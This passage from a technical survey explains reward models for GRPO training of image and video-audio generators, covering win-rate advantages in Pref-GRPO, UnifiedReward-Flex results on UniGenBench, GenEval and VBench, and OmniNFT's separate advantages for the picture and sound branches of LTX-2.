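Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out. But GRPO normalises win rates as well as scores, so the advantages remain large even when the images are almost equally good. One difference is that, with win rates, D gains nothing from a higher score once it beats every other image. If its score rose to 3.40, its advantage would rise from 1.60 to 1.73 with scores but stay at 1.34 with win rates. Win rates also can't correct a consistent bias. If the reward model always prefers the darkest image, that image will win every comparison.

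To separate the effect of win rates from that of a better judge, the researchers converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. They report that this greatly reduced the darkening, so the form of the reward seems to matter, though the arithmetic doesn't fully explain why. But it raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points. Switching to pairwise judgments from UnifiedReward-Think added another 5.1, so most of the improvement in following prompts came from the judge.

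Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92. This suggests the method can tolerate occasional mistakes, but random errors don't push training in one direction the way a preference for dark images would.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight images increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

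### Training with UnifiedReward-Flex

For GRPO, *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* combines UnifiedReward-Flex's verdicts on separate dimensions with its overall verdict:

$$A_i = 0.7\,A_i^{\text{dimensions}} + 0.3\,A_i^{\text{overall}}$$

The first advantage comes from the image's average win rate on the three fixed dimensions, and the second from its overall win rate, which also reflects any dimensions the model added. Using only the overall win rate gave 71.13 on UniGenBench, compared with 73.95 for using both.

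The table shows scores for FLUX.1-dev after training with different rewards. The UniGenBench scores are not comparable with those in *Pref-GRPO* because they come from a different judge, based on Qwen3-VL.

| Reward during training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.39 | 62.18 | – |
| PickScore | 58.63 | 58.76 | 102 |
| HPSv3 | 57.98 | 61.14 | 103 |
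| UnifiedReward | 60.87 | 66.25 | 109 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.89 | 68.20 | 124 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 73.95 | 69.62 | 143 |

Both specialist reward models made the generator worse at following prompts, while all three UnifiedReward models made it better. UnifiedReward-Flex did best, but its lead over UnifiedReward-Think was 5.1 points on UniGenBench, whose prompts resemble the training prompts, and only 1.4 on GenEval. The gains were smaller with a stronger generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, which improved from 78.93 to 81.54 on UniGenBench and from 78.99 to 81.22 on GenEval.

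For video, training Wan2.1 with UnifiedReward-Flex raised its VBench total from 80.81 to 83.08. Training with a specialist reward can reduce motion. VideoReward lowered the score for the amount of motion from 58.6 to 41.6, possibly because a video with little movement has fewer visible faults. UnifiedReward-Think left the score almost unchanged at 58.3, and UnifiedReward-Flex raised it to 70.8. UnifiedReward-Flex added only 0.5 to the motion score of the newer Wan2.2, which was already 80.0.

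These results support using one reward model for both images and videos. They don't show that learning to judge text answers helps, because the developers trained UnifiedReward-Flex from a model that could already judge text answers and didn't test a version without that ability.

### Separate rewards for picture and sound

Some developers still combine specialist reward models, particularly for outputs that no UnifiedReward model can judge. *OmniNFT* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) trained LTX-2, which generates video and sound together, using five specialist rewards. VideoAlign and HPSv3 score the picture, Audiobox Aesthetics scores the sound, CLAP measures how well the sound matches the text, and DeSync measures timing errors between sound and picture.

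A single score for a clip with picture and sound can't show which of the two is good. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of 1,400 generated clips were above average for picture and below average for sound, or the reverse. In one example, a clip has an advantage of −0.4 for its picture and 0.3 for its sound. The sum is −0.1, so training on it would discourage the good sound along with the poor picture.

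LTX-2 has separate branches for video and audio, so the researchers sent each branch its own advantage:

$$\tilde{A}_{\text{video}} = A_{\text{video}} + A_{\text{sync}}, \qquad \tilde{A}_{\text{audio}} = A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{sync}}$$

Both branches receive the advantage for synchronisation because both affect it. If the synchronisation advantage were 0.2 in the example, the video branch would get −0.2 and the audio branch 0.5. Training would then make that picture less likely and that sound more likely.

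| Training method | Visual quality | Audio quality | DeSync (lower is better) | JavisScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.038 | 5.197 | 0.569 | 0.192 |
| One combined advantage | 3.209 | 5.523 | 0.412 | 0.185 |
| Separate advantages | 3.264 | 5.399 | 0.322 | 0.199 |
| Full OmniNFT method | 3.326 | 5.715 | 0.269 | 0.220 |

Compared with one combined advantage, separate advantages improved synchronisation but slightly lowered audio quality. The full method also limits how much the video branch's training signal changes the early audio layers and gives more weight to the parts of the picture that produce sound.

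These results are also partly circular, because VideoAlign, CLAP and DeSync were both rewards and test measures. JavisScore, which also measures synchronisation, was not a reward. With a single combined advantage, DeSync improved but JavisScore got slightly worse, so synchronisation may not have improved. The full method improved both scores, which is stronger evidence of better synchronisation.

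A single model can provide separate rewards. UnifiedReward 2.0 and UnifiedReward-Flex already judge several dimensions separately. Omni-RewardModel-BT could, in principle, score a clip's picture and sound separately, using a different written criterion for each. But its training data contained no sound, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their specialist models with a unified one.
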